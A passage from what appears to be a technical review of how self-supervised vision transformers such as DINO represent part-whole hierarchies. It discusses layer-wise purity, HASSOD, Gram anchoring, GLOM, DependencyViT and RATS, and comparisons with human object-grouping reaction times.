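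Biederman's theory needs this kind of reuse. But a two-dimensional map can distort distances between lists of several hundred numbers, and Amir and colleagues give no score for how strongly the keys grouped by part. Their clustering method also found tyres, spokes, a frame and a saddle in photographs of both a bicycle and a unicycle. On 1,500 pictures of animal faces, it found parts such as ears and foreheads across different species.

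However, a cluster such as "spokes" represents a kind of part, so it doesn't separate the front wheel's spokes from the back wheel's. Amir and colleagues had a similar problem matching individual points between pictures. Points on an animal's tail all had similar features, so the researchers added information from the surrounding patches. Using an earlier layer, which retains more information about position, also helped. Without the surrounding patches, keys from two layers before the last matched 52.3% of points correctly, compared with 47.1% for keys from the last layer.

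Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on more recent networks in *DINOv3*. Given a marked point on one object, the network had to find the corresponding point on another object of the same kind. DINOv3 found 58.7% of the points and DINOv2 56.1%. Two networks that learned from captions, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, found 42.6% and 23.1%. Self-supervision and size are not enough to explain the difference, because Web-DINO, a self-supervised network about as large as DINOv3, found only 32.2%. Since the test only compares objects of the same kind, it is weaker evidence of reuse than matching a part of a bicycle to the same part of a unicycle.

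### The depth at which each level is clearest

If a network assembled wholes from parts, as in Biederman's account of human vision, we might expect parts to be clearest in a lower layer than the one where objects are clearest. Walmer and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Matters* by scoring every layer of six 12-layer networks: CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT and one trained on human labels.

For objects and parts, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the patches inside each human-drawn outline and clustered the averages. They then calculated the clusters' purity, the share of items that carry the most common label in their cluster. For whole pictures, they clustered the class token's embeddings for 5,000 photographs from 50 categories.

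Purity for whole pictures rose until the last layer in every network except BEiT. Purity for objects and parts also rose with depth but peaked slightly earlier, around layers 9 to 11, and earlier still in BEiT. Walmer and colleagues report the same peak range for parts and objects, whereas parts would peak in earlier layers than objects if the networks simply progressed from parts to objects to whole pictures.

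They also tested two tasks that rely on patch-level detail: following an object's outline through a video, and matching points between two objects of the same kind. The table shows the layer where each network did best.

| Network | Naming the picture | Following an outline | Matching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo v3 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
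| MAE | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 9 | 8 |

BEiT's early peaks probably come from its design. BEiT has to use its own last layers to restore the hidden patches, whereas MAE restores pixels with a separate network that developers discard after training.

In most of the networks, the layers that are best for local detail come before the layer that is best for the whole picture. But naming a picture means identifying its category, and categories belong to a hierarchy of kinds, not of parts and wholes.

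Walmer and colleagues' measurements of attention are also hard to reconcile with a simple progression from parts to whole objects. In all six networks, the match between attention maps and the foreground levelled off at around layers 3 to 6, well before the purity of parts peaked. Attention was partly long-range in the first layers, became more local around layers 3 to 6, and then spread out again, except in MAE and BEiT. A rough whole followed by details is closer to Navon's order than to Biederman's. However, layers don't correspond to moments in human vision, and separating an object from its background requires much less than recognising it.

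Purity also doesn't measure whether the network can find where a part ends. People supplied the outlines, so a high score shows only that the network represents wings, for example, differently from legs.

The label-trained network had the highest purity for parts, with DINO and MoCo v3 close behind and CLIP below them. But in Zhu and colleagues' search for bird parts, the label-trained network did much worse than DINO and MoCo v3. The tests used different label-trained networks and pictures, and Zhu and colleagues compared patches around single points instead of whole outlined parts. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

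Results also depend on model size. An appendix to *Teaching Matters* reports that a larger BEiT was far better than the smaller one at grouping parts and equalled the best networks, while larger versions of MAE did worse than the smaller one. Both improved with size at matching points, however, BEiT from 24.1% to 37.5% and MAE from 22.7% to 27.7%, so it is too early to rank training tasks by how well they produce parts.

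Every network also had attention heads that attended mainly to a neighbouring patch in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. Walmer and colleagues argue that a transformer needs such heads to check whether two features are next to each other in a particular arrangement. They didn't disable the heads to see whether this ability disappeared.

### A tree made from regions that cover one another

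In *HASSOD*, Cao, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tried to connect parts to their wholes using an object detector that learns without human labels. Clusters and purity scores don't make that connection. They cite Palmer and Biederman as inspiration, and write that HASSOD "understands the part-to-whole object composition like humans do".

HASSOD divides a picture into 3,600 patches and takes each patch's features from the last layer of a DINO network. Each patch begins as its own region. HASSOD repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the most similar features, giving each new region the average of its patches' features. It records all the regions when the highest similarity between neighbours drops to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It then tidies the borders and removes very small regions and likely background.

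To build the tree, the program compares the areas of the recorded regions. Region A becomes a child of region B if

- more than 90% of A's pixels lie in B,
- less than 90% of B's pixels lie in A, and
- B is the smallest region that meets both conditions.

A region without a parent counts as a whole object, its children count as parts, and everything below them counts as a subpart.

Much of the hierarchy comes from this procedure. Merging can only join regions, so each region at 0.2 is made up of complete regions from 0.4, and each region at 0.1 of complete regions from 0.2. The regions would nest whatever the features were, and with suitable thresholds the same program could build a tree from the patches' colours alone. The three thresholds also limit the tree to about three levels, and Cao and colleagues chose them mainly to keep the number of regions manageable.

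DINO's features determine which regions merge first, and therefore where the boundaries fall. In some pictures, the result is close to how a person would divide the object, with an eye inside a face inside a cat, or a tyre inside a wheel inside a vehicle. But in one of the paper's illustrations, the upper part of an aircraft is made up of a left wing, a right wing and a person standing on the aircraft. The person's region is inside the aircraft's, even though a person isn't part of an aircraft.

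Cao and colleagues report other failures of HASSOD. It treats the upper and lower halves of a person as two whole objects in one picture, and merges the lower bodies of two players into one object in another. In a third, it finds no region that covers an entire motorcycle. They attribute this failure to how different the motorcycle's parts are.

These failures show how hard it is to use one similarity score for every level. For the motorcycle to form one region, its wheel has to resemble its engine more than it resembles the road. For the wheel to stand out as a part, it also has to differ from the engine. The players' legs resemble each other because they are the same kind of part, even though they belong to different people.

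DINO's features may still contain information about the whole motorcycle. Li and colleagues found object grouping along particular directions in DINOv2's embeddings, which a similarity score calculated from the whole embedding could miss.

SAM, which learned to outline objects with human supervision, outlines each key on a keyboard separately, whereas HASSOD groups the keys together. By Kimchi's account, people may see many small, closely packed elements as texture, so HASSOD's grouping may be at least as humanlike as SAM's.

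In a second stage, Cao and colleagues trained the detector on these regions and their levels, so that it could find objects in new pictures and predict whether each was a whole, a part or a subpart. They measured average recall, roughly the share of outlined regions that a detector finds. On SA-1B, a collection of pictures with very fine outlines, HASSOD scored 26.0%, compared with 17.0% for the best earlier self-supervised detector and 60.8% for SAM, which had produced the outlines. In a test on other pictures, training the detector to predict levels as well raised recall from 20.2% to 20.6%.

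These figures measure only the regions, not the tree. Cao and colleagues don't measure how often people would agree with a region's level or parent, and they acknowledge that HASSOD's levels don't always match human perception. Their claim that HASSOD understands composition as people do therefore rests on selected pictures. A better test would compare HASSOD's trees with wholes and parts that people had outlined, and with trees that the same program builds from an untrained network's features.

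### How long training blurs the patches

Clustering and merging both depend on the similarities between patches, which can get worse as training continues. Siméoni and colleagues observed this in DINOv3, whose largest version has 6.7 billion weights. They trained it with DINO's task of matching views and a second task, iBOT, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student but not from the teacher.

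The network kept getting better at classifying images as training went on. Its patch features were most useful for labelling the kind of object at each location after about 200,000 steps, then got worse until the network did this task less well than it had early in training.

Affinity maps, which show how similar a chosen patch is to every other patch, changed too. At 200,000 steps, the similar patches formed smooth, well-defined areas. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become similar to the chosen patch. The patches' embeddings had moved closer to that of the class token, which suggests that information about the whole picture was displacing local information.

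To counter this, Siméoni and colleagues developed Gram anchoring. The method uses the Gram matrix, which is the table of similarities between all pairs of patches in a picture. They save a copy of the network from early in training and add an error term that grows as the current network's table departs from the early one:

Gram error = Σ_{i,j} (x_i · x_j − y_i · y_j)²

Here x_i is the current network's embedding of patch i and y_i is the early copy's, both scaled to length 1. Suppose a picture has two patches of wheel and one of road. Each wheel patch has a similarity of 0.1 to the road patch in the early copy and 0.5 in the current network. Each of the two wheel-road pairs appears twice in the table, so the error is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64. The embeddings can change without increasing the error, as long as the similarities between them stay the same.

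Siméoni and colleagues added this term after a million steps, and the labelling of patches improved within the next 10,000 steps. On the ADE20K photographs, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early copy processed the pictures at twice the resolution. Accuracy at naming pictures fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. Copies saved after 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but a copy saved after a million steps worked poorly because its own patch similarities had already deteriorated.

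Gram anchoring can repair the similarities that matter for labelling a scene, but this is weak evidence about whether a network distinguishes an object's parts. A network can score well on a label such as "building" even if it represents the building's windows and walls in the same way.

### Details that labels don't capture

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*. They trained pairs of networks in four sizes, with 12 layers in the two smaller sizes and 24 and 32 in the larger ones. One network in each pair learned only by matching views, and the other also predicted the teacher's output for hidden patches. The two networks otherwise had the same design, training pictures and settings, unlike the seven networks that Li and colleagues compared.

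Adding the hidden-patch task improved the labelling of regions at every model size. But in one of the 12-layer pairs, it also made parts less distinct in the affinity maps, which the region labels don't capture. The maps from the network that only matched views distinguished a building's windows from the surrounding wall, while in those from the network with the extra task, the similarity spread across the building. This loss of detail was less marked in the 24-layer pair.

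To measure such changes without human labels, Weng and colleagues cut out a tenth of a picture, enlarged it and looked for the best match for each of its patches in the full picture. A match was correct if it lay inside the area they had cut out. The extra task lowered matching accuracy by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points in the two smaller networks. It raised accuracy by 3.3 and 4.0 points in the two larger ones, but simple probes on their last layer became worse at recovering colour and texture.

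Matching also affects binding. In videos where two similar dogs overlapped, the 12-layer network with the extra task was more likely to confuse one dog with the other. The problem was smaller in the 24-layer network.

Weng and colleagues then tested Gram anchoring on networks with the extra task. In the 12-layer network, the standard method raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%. Accuracy reached 40.8% when they took the first anchor from a network trained without the extra task. In the 24-layer network, this change made colour and texture easier to recover but lowered matching accuracy. The standard method had little effect on how easily colour and texture could be recovered.

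The results suggest that an anchor can preserve only the distinctions present in its similarities. If the early copy already represents windows and walls alike, copying its Gram matrix will not separate them again. This is still a hypothesis, and the networks tested are much smaller than the largest DINOv3 and learned from far fewer pictures. Since the effects changed with size among the four sizes tested, they may not hold for DINOv3 itself.

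The matching test is also only indirect evidence about parts, because a network could match a patch of window by its position without representing it as a window. The evidence that windows blur into walls comes from affinity maps of selected pictures. Weng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with parts that people have outlined.

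## Networks built to hold a part-whole tree

HASSOD builds its tree outside the network. Other researchers have changed the network itself to hold the tree, motivated by an argument that ordinary networks are badly suited to part-whole hierarchies.

### The fixed-wiring argument

Different pictures need different part-whole trees. A picture of a bicycle, for example, needs a tree with one node for the bicycle and one for each wheel. A conventional computer program can allocate memory for each node as needed and link parts to wholes with pointers. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, points out that a neural network can't do this, because what a neuron does depends on its connection weights, which can't change completely from one picture to the next.

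Hinton's earlier capsule networks reserved a group of neurons, called a capsule, for every type of part in every region of the picture, and connected the few that a given picture needed. They had some success on small collections of pictures but did not scale well. Hinton blames the need to decide in advance which parts are of the same type. If a car's headlight and an eye share a capsule, the capsule can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If they have separate capsules, the network can't use the fact that headlights sit on a car much as eyes sit on a face.

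Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, make a broader case about how networks represent objects. If a network has one feature each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear activates all four, but so does a green apple beside a red pear, so the active features don't show which color belongs to which fruit. They also distinguish a part-whole hierarchy from the hierarchy of features found in most networks, where later layers detect more complex patterns. In a part-whole hierarchy, the network separates each part from its surroundings as an object in its own right, and the relation "is part of" can apply to any pair of objects.

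A single tree may not be enough to describe a picture. Greff and colleagues give the example of a stack of chairs, which is one object to someone moving it and several to someone counting the chairs. A page of text divides into lines or into sentences, and neither division fits inside the other.

The argument is weaker against transformers than against older networks. According to Greff and colleagues, the architecture and weights largely determine where information flows in a regular network, and both are fixed once training ends. But a transformer computes new attention weights for each picture, so two patches can exchange a lot of information in one picture and almost none in another. It also keeps a separate embedding for each patch, which allows "red" to stay with the apple. Greff and colleagues list self-attention among the designs that give objects separate "slots". The same-object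 probe suggests that DINOv2 binds patches to some extent.

Fixed wiring also doesn't prevent a transformer from representing trees of different shapes. The trees in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments varied in shape, and probes could still identify most of the hidden symbols. The remaining argument is that a standard transformer has no place reserved for the nodes of a tree, so it has to learn where to put them.

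### How GLOM would work

GLOM is Hinton's proposal for providing such places. He presents it as an imaginary system and reports no experiments with it.

GLOM gives each location in the picture, such as a patch, a column of embeddings, one for each level of the hierarchy. Hinton suggests about five levels. In the column for a patch on a nostril, the embeddings might represent the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All columns share the same weights, and each can represent whatever is at its location, so GLOM doesn't reserve neurons for particular parts such as noses.

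GLOM updates all the embeddings again and again. Each new embedding is a weighted average of four contributions:

1. A prediction from the level below in the same column. A bottom-up network turns a nose with a certain position and angle into a face with a certain position and angle.
2. A prediction from the level above in the same column. A top-down network takes the face embedding and the location, and predicts the part to expect there. The same face embedding yields a nose in one place and a mouth in another.
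3. The embedding's own previous value.
4. An average of the embeddings at the same level in nearby columns, in which similar embeddings count for more.

For the fourth contribution, the weight that location x gives to location y is

weight(x, y) = exp(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x · L_z)

where L_x is the embedding at location x and β sets how strongly the average favours similar embeddings.

After enough updates, all locations on a nose should have nearly identical embeddings at the nose level, and all locations on the face should have nearly identical embeddings at the face level. Hinton calls these areas of agreement "islands", and they serve as the nodes of the tree. A nose belongs to a face if its island lies inside the face's island. The network can therefore represent a different tree for each picture without changing its wiring.

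Hinton would train GLOM by masked reconstruction, with extra error terms that reward agreement between the levels. He objects to training a network to match crops of a picture at the object level, because two crops of the same scene can contain different objects, such as A and B in one and B and C in the other. This is a reason to doubt that self-distillation alone is a good way to learn about separate objects in crowded pictures.

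### A face with two eyes

In a simplified example, a picture has one patch on each eye of a face and one on the wall behind it, and each object-level embedding has only two numbers. The first is positive for a face and negative for a wall. The second estimates how far the centre of the face lies to one side. The bottom-up network predicts (2, 1) from one eye and (2, −1) from the other, so both predictions indicate a face but place its centre differently. The wall patch starts at (−2, 0).

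With β set to 1, the left eye's embedding has a product of 5 with itself, 3 with the right eye's embedding and −4 with the wall's. The formula turns these into weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. The weighted average is about (2, 0.76) for the left eye and, by symmetry, about (2, −0.76) for the right eye. If GLOM used only this contribution, repeated updates would shrink the 0.76 to 0.40, then 0.06, then almost zero. Both eye patches would end up at (2, 0), forming one island, while the wall patch would hardly move.

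In GLOM, the two eyes have to remain separate islands at the part level. Both embeddings represent an eye, so they would have to differ enough in position or angle that averaging doesn't merge them. DINOv2 has a similar difficulty with two identical cars. GLOM's top-down network helps somewhat, because it can use the same face embedding to predict a left eye at one location and a right eye at the other.

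If something hid the mouth, the patch there could get the face embedding from its neighbours, and the top-down network could then predict a mouth. In the boards experiment, the transformer appeared to restore a hidden root object similarly, using the composite and the object's position in it.

Position and angle also matter to Hinton because he believes that people describe a shape relative to its own axes. He cites a demonstration in which people imagine a cube with one corner at the bottom and the opposite corner directly above it, then point to the remaining corners. They typically point to four, arranged in a square halfway up, although there are six. Hinton thinks they keep the fourfold symmetry that a cube has in its usual position. A network that worked as people do should presumably make the same mistake.

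### Whether clusters of similar patches do the same job

Hinton shows that a transformer becomes equivalent to GLOM with a few changes. Every layer uses the same weights, and each embedding serves as its own query, key and value. The parallel attention heads become the levels of the hierarchy, and each level interacts only with the ones directly above and below it.

These changes simplify how parts support one another. In a standard transformer, a patch that might show a mouth could use one attention head to detect a nose in the right place and another to detect an eye. In GLOM, the mouth, nose and eye each predict a face, and they support one another if the predictions agree.

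A standard transformer has only one embedding per patch in each layer, but that embedding can contain information about several levels of the tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' construction, for example, handles a four-level tree with one embedding per token, although all their trees had the same shape.

Clusters of similar patches, like those in DINO's features, resemble GLOM's islands, but a cluster of spokes can include both wheels of a bicycle, whereas GLOM needs an island for each wheel. Clustering also compares the same embeddings at every level, which made HASSOD's motorcycle hard to group. GLOM has separate embeddings for each level, so the motorcycle's wheel and engine could differ at the part level and still be identical at the object level. The directions that mark individual objects in DINOv2 are closer to Hinton's idea, but they cover only one level.

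### Reversing the direction of attention

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Dependency Transformers*, changed the attention calculation to make it produce a tree. In standard attention, each patch gathers information from other patches, with weights that add up to one. In their network, DependencyViT, each patch sends out its information, and the shares it sends add up to one:

standard: output of i = Σ_j a(i, j) × v_j

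reversed: output of i = Σ_j a(j, i) × v_j

The patch that receives the largest share counts as the sender's parent. A patch therefore has one parent but can have many children, as in a tree. A learned control also lets patches send less in later layers, and once a patch stops sending, it does not start again.

To extract a tree, Ding and colleagues average the attention weights over all layers and apply a standard algorithm that finds the strongest tree connecting the patches. The algorithm returns a tree for any set of weights, so getting one is not a finding. They tested whether the tree's branches match parts that people have outlined. The table gives the average overlap, out of 100, on two collections of pictures.

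| Network | Labels used in training | Method of finding parts | Pascal-Part | Car-Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Picture categories | Clustering | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| DeiT | Picture categories | Tree | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| DependencyViT | Picture categories | Tree | 23.2 | 22.6 |
| iBOT | None | Tree | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| DependencyViT | None | Tree | 28.7 | 27.0 |

The self-supervised version of DependencyViT learned without labels, using iBOT's training method. It beat iBOT, which has standard attention, by 3.6 points on one collection and 1.3 on the other. iBOT in turn beat the version of DependencyViT trained on picture categories. So reversed attention helps, but the training task matters at least as much.

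Extracting a tree instead of clusters raised DeiT's scores more than reversing the attention did. Some of that gain may be an artefact of having more candidates to match against the human outlines, since the clustering method produced 20 regions while a tree has a branch for every patch.

Removing patches gives better evidence that reversed attention changes how the network works. Ding and colleagues took networks trained to name pictures and dropped, in four stages, the patches that had received the least information. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with standard attention but only 1.7 with reversed attention. The smaller drop is what one would expect if the dropped patches had already passed their information to their parents.

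Unlike the kind of tree Palmer described, this one has only patches as nodes, so a wheel has no node of its own and one of its patches has to represent it. The overlap scores also don't measure whether a wheel's branch is attached to the right vehicle. In one picture, DependencyViT put two birds on separate branches, which is a hint about binding. Ding and colleagues list this as a failure because the task was to outline both birds together.

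### Parts that emerge in registers

*RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (Yang, Neskovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, RATS, in which patches can exchange information only through registers, extra tokens that belong to no particular patch. In each layer, the registers gather information from the patches, then exchange information with other registers in the same attention head. The patches then gather information from the registers. The larger version has 192 registers, 16 for each of its 12 heads.

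The training uses no labels and no error term for parts. Yang and colleagues use DINO's matching task unchanged, except that they replace the class token with the average of the registers. After training, they divide the picture into regions by assigning each patch to the register whose embedding it most resembles.

In the table, "overlap" measures how much these regions overlap with human outlines of parts in PartImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. "Agreement" is the average over five collections of the adjusted Rand index, the measure used in the test of DINO's bird parts. AdaSlot is an earlier network in which a variable number of slots compete to represent objects.

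| Network | Regions | Overlap with human parts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 12 | 25.8 | 7.9 |
| DINOv3 | 12 | 32.6 | 12.3 |
| RATS | 12 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| AdaSlot | 33 | 30.7 | 19.3 |
| RATS | 33 | 46.9 | 21.1 |
| RATS | 192 | 48.8 | 19.6 |

The paper's main claim is that RATS beats the best earlier method, AdaSlot, by 12 points in overlap, averaged over the five collections. In that comparison, RATS has 192 registers and AdaSlot has 33 slots. When both have 33 regions, the lead is just under 10 points. More regions raise the overlap score because several of them can count towards one part. On the agreement measure, where extra regions don't have this advantage, RATS with 192 registers is almost level with AdaSlot.

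RATS often splits a part into several regions. When Yang and colleagues allowed only one region per human-labeled part, the overlap for a smaller version of RATS on PartImageNet fell from 45.7 to 30.8. They acknowledge that the regions follow what tends to occur together in pictures and may not be the parts a person would name.

They also looked for reuse by learning a dictionary of typical register embeddings. An entry for car tyres also picked out bicycle wheels, and in a picture of Pegasus, separate entries picked out a four-legged animal's head and body and a bird's wings. But the entries were inconsistent. On average, about 32% of the registers matched to an entry attended to that entry's most common part, compared with 15% for a random baseline.

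RATS finds a flat set of parts. Each patch belongs to one register's region, and no larger region represents the whole bird. Yang and colleagues suggest that exchange between registers joins parts into larger structures, but they illustrate this without measuring it. For tasks such as outlining objects, they restore ordinary attention between patches because the registers alone pass on too little information.

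### A version of GLOM with five levels

*Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) describes a network with GLOM's separate levels. An encoder produces an embedding for every location at every level. Bottom-up and top-down networks connect neighbouring levels. They run repeatedly, each time moving each part's embedding a small step towards the top-down network's prediction. A "canonical lock" is a stable angle between the embedding of a part and that of its whole.

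This inner loop needs no labels, but the network learns the hierarchy itself from labels and does not have to discover it. Modi and Rawat defined five levels for photographs of faces and trained a classifier for each. The lowest level has 11 classes, including left eye and right eye. These two merge into "eyes" at the second level, join the eyebrows in "upper face" at the third, and become part of "face" at the fourth. Hair joins the face at the fifth.

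For one face, the network labelled 91.9% of pixels correctly at the lowest level and 98.2% at the highest, where it only had to separate face from background. Modi and Rawat claim that the network can learn from a single example and generalise to a whole test set, but they leave the quantitative results to a later paper.

The design limits what those results could show about binding in two ways. The classifiers label every face "face", so in a photograph of two people, one could not tell from the labels alone whose eye was whose. Agreement between levels is also not good evidence of a tree. Modi and Rawat report that the inner loop converges even when the embeddings are random, and that one therefore can't tell from a low error whether good islands have formed.

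### Whether the tree is missing or only hidden

These designs could be supplying something that plain transformers lack, or they could be making explicit what plain transformers already represent.

RATS provides the best evidence that standard self-supervised transformers are missing something. It was trained on the same task as DINO, but with 12 regions its overlap with human parts was 15 points higher. However, DINO has no registers, so the researchers had to find its regions another way, and a better method might narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues themselves think that parts are already latent in self-supervised features and that the difficulty is extracting them. DependencyViT's small lead over iBOT fits that view.

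Modi and Rawat, by contrast, say they were wrong to assume in earlier work that the layers of a transformer naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. They don't present measurements to support this change of mind.

The view that plain transformers already represent parts has more support for recurring parts, such as wheels and heads, since clustering DINO's features also finds them. Researchers could test this view directly by freezing a DINO network, training a set of registers only to read its patches, and comparing the resulting parts with those of RATS. Similar scores would mean that DINO's features already contained the parts.

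None of the three designs has been shown to learn nesting without labels. RATS does not represent wholes, Modi and Rawat supplied the tree, and Ding and colleagues did not score whether the network matched parts to the right wholes. A simple test would be a photograph of two faces side by side, where the network would have to group each pair of eyes with the right face while still representing each eye as a separate part.

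## Comparisons with human judgements, gaze and brain activity

Most of the image experiments so far compared networks with outlines that people had drawn. An outline shows where people put a boundary when they have time to be careful, but not which objects they found hard to make out. A network could therefore reproduce the outlines and still have trouble with different pictures than people do. Reaction times, eye movements and brain recordings are other ways to compare networks with people.

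### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether the dots were on the same object. One dot was always at the centre of the picture, on an object that overlapped another. The second dot was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. The students kept their eyes on the central dot and pressed a button as quickly as they could without making mistakes.

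The researchers matched the distances between the dots for the two answers, so nobody could use distance to guess the answer. They used 255 photographs, each with four positions for the second dot, which makes 1,020 trials. Each student saw each photograph with only one of these positions.

The students were right 90% of the time and answered faster when both dots lay on one object, an effect called the same-object advantage. Psychologists explain this by supposing that attending to one point on an object helps to select the whole object. When one same-object trial and one different-object trial were chosen at random, the same-object trial had the faster average time in 71% of cases at the shorter distance between dots and 62% at the longer distance. Moving the second dot further away slowed people down when it was on the same object but made little difference when it was on another one.

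Adeli and colleagues report that people took longer on same-object trials when the dots lay on parts with different textures, when a boundary inside the object ran between them, or when a dot was on a narrow part or near an edge. This suggests that an object's parts affect people's responses even when the question is only about the whole. However, the paper gives no figures for these effects, and the researchers did not design the trials to separate them. People were also slower when a picture contained several objects of the same kind, which resembles DINOv2's difficulty with identical cars.

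### Predicting how long people take

To test whether a network could do the task, Adeli and colleagues joined its last-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots into one list. They trained a small two-layer network, the readout, to answer "same" or "different" from this list, using about 30,000 similar trials on other photographs. They then tested the readout on the 1,020 trials that people had done, where guessing would be right half the time.

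They trained a second readout to predict the students' average reaction time on each trial. They trained it on 90% of the trials, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until every trial had a prediction. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual reaction times put the trials in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Reaction times are noisy, so no network could predict them perfectly. The researchers therefore split the students into two random halves and correlated the average times of one half with those of the other. Over 20 such splits, the correlation averaged 0.42, which they call the noise ceiling. They compared each network's predictions with the same half-groups and divided the result by the ceiling:

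scaled correlation = correlation with half the students / 0.42

For DINOv3, this is 0.348 / 0.42, or 0.83. The table lists the results for all nine networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design, and its DINOv3 version learned by copying a DINOv3 transformer.

| Network | Training | Grouping accuracy (%) | Correlation with reaction times | Scaled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised, large dataset | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
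| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised, large dataset | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Copied from DINOv3, large dataset | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | Self-supervised | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | Self-supervised | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer | Human labels, large dataset | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Supervised transformer | Human labels | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
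| Supervised ConvNeXt | Human labels, large dataset | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt | Human labels | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

All five transformers and convolutional networks that learned from self-supervision, either directly or by copying another model, did better than the four that learned from labels. The paper credits the DINO training objective in particular, but the original DINO did slightly worse than MAE on both measures. DINOv2 and DINOv3 beat MAE, but they also learned from much more data, so the table does not show that self-distillation is the better training task.

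A perfect model would have a scaled correlation above 1, so 0.83 is further from perfect than it seems. A score of 1 means that the network predicts one half of the students as well as the other half does, and the other half's averages are noisy. By the usual theory of measurement error, a model that predicted the true average time for every trial exactly would have a correlation of about √0.42, or 0.65, with half the students, which is a scaled correlation of about 1.5.

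DINOv3's predictions separate same-object from different-object trials, and they also correlate with the students' average times within each of the four conditions, at 0.32 to 0.43. The least successful network, the ConvNeXt trained on the smaller set of labels, had correlations of 0.20 to 0.33. Adeli and colleagues did not include an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much even these lower correlations depend on having learned about objects.

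They also don't say whether they kept the four trials from each photograph together when they split the trials into training and test sets. If they didn't, a readout could have learned from the training trials that a particular photograph slows people down, and used this to predict the test trials for the same photograph without learning anything about grouping.

The researchers also replaced the two-layer readout with a linear one, and the ranking of the nine networks stayed the same. They reasonably conclude that the ranking reflects the embeddings and not the power of the readout. But a linear readout, like the linear probe in the study by Li and colleagues, cannot directly compare the two patches. It could learn that people are slow when a dot lies near an edge or on a narrow part, so some of the correlation with reaction times may come from such properties of single patches.

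To measure grouping without training a readout, Adeli and colleagues compared the central patch with every other patch and checked whether the most similar ones lay on the same object. Networks that did better on this measure also predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks. This supports the idea that patch similarity is related to how easily people group patches. But there were only nine networks, and several share a design or training method, so something else they have in common could produce the same pattern.

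*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, simulated how attention might spread through an object. The simulation starts at the central dot and repeatedly adds connected patches that closely resemble the region covered so far, until it reaches the second dot. It therefore takes longer to reach a distant dot on the same object, as the students did. The simulation predicted reaction times better with features from self-supervised transformers than with features from convolutional networks, although none of the transformers had been trained on the task or on object labels.

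Unlike a readout fitted to people's reaction times, the simulation offers an explanation of why people slow down with distance. But the researchers added the spreading outside the network, to its finished features, so the simulation's success doesn't show that the transformer itself groups an object step by step.

### Copying one network's similarities into another

If the similarities between patches account for the match with people, changing them should change the match. Adeli and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last block of each of the four label-trained networks. The retraining aimed to keep each network naming pictures correctly while making its Gram matrix, the table of patch similarities used in Gram anchoring, more like DINOv3's.

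Grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. The scaled correlation with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for the transformer trained on the large dataset and from 0.59 to 0.70 for the other transformer. The convolutional networks improved less.

To test whether DINOv3 had improved the networks in some more general way, the researchers also trained the two transformers to match only DINOv3's class token, which summarises the whole picture. This left the scaled correlations at 0.59 and 0.58, so the gain evidently depends on information about patches. A further test could copy the Gram matrix of a network that predicts people poorly, to find out whether DINOv3's particular similarities matter or whether any extra training on patches would help.

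This is better evidence than the correlation across nine networks, because the researchers changed the similarities. But it doesn't show that the retrained networks use the grouping. The benefit appeared only in what a readout could extract from them. They named pictures, the one task they were trained to do, just as accurately as networks retrained without the Gram matrix.

### Why MAE does well here and badly elsewhere

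MAE grouped patches better than the label-trained transformers in the dot experiment, but did much worse than a label-trained network in the same-object probe study by Li and colleagues. Although the two studies used different baselines, their results can be roughly compared by the share of the possible gain over the baseline that each model achieved.

| Study | MAE | Label-trained transformers |
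|---|---|---|
| Adeli and colleagues | 61% | 41% and 44% |
| Li and colleagues | 14% | 42% |

The label-trained transformers come out much the same in both studies, so the result that needs explaining is MAE's.

The choice of layer can't explain why the two studies got different results for MAE. Adeli and colleagues used the last layer of every network, while Li and colleagues reported the best one, which should have favoured MAE in Li and colleagues' study, where it did badly. Using the last layer might have lowered the score of the label-trained transformers in Adeli and colleagues' study, but Li and colleagues describe the accuracy of theirs as largely consistent across layers.

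The balance of pairs is also unlikely to explain the difference in results on its own. Nearly three quarters of the pairs in the probe study lay on different objects, whereas the dot experiment had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. But Singal also used equal numbers, with a similar probe, and MAE still did little better than guessing.

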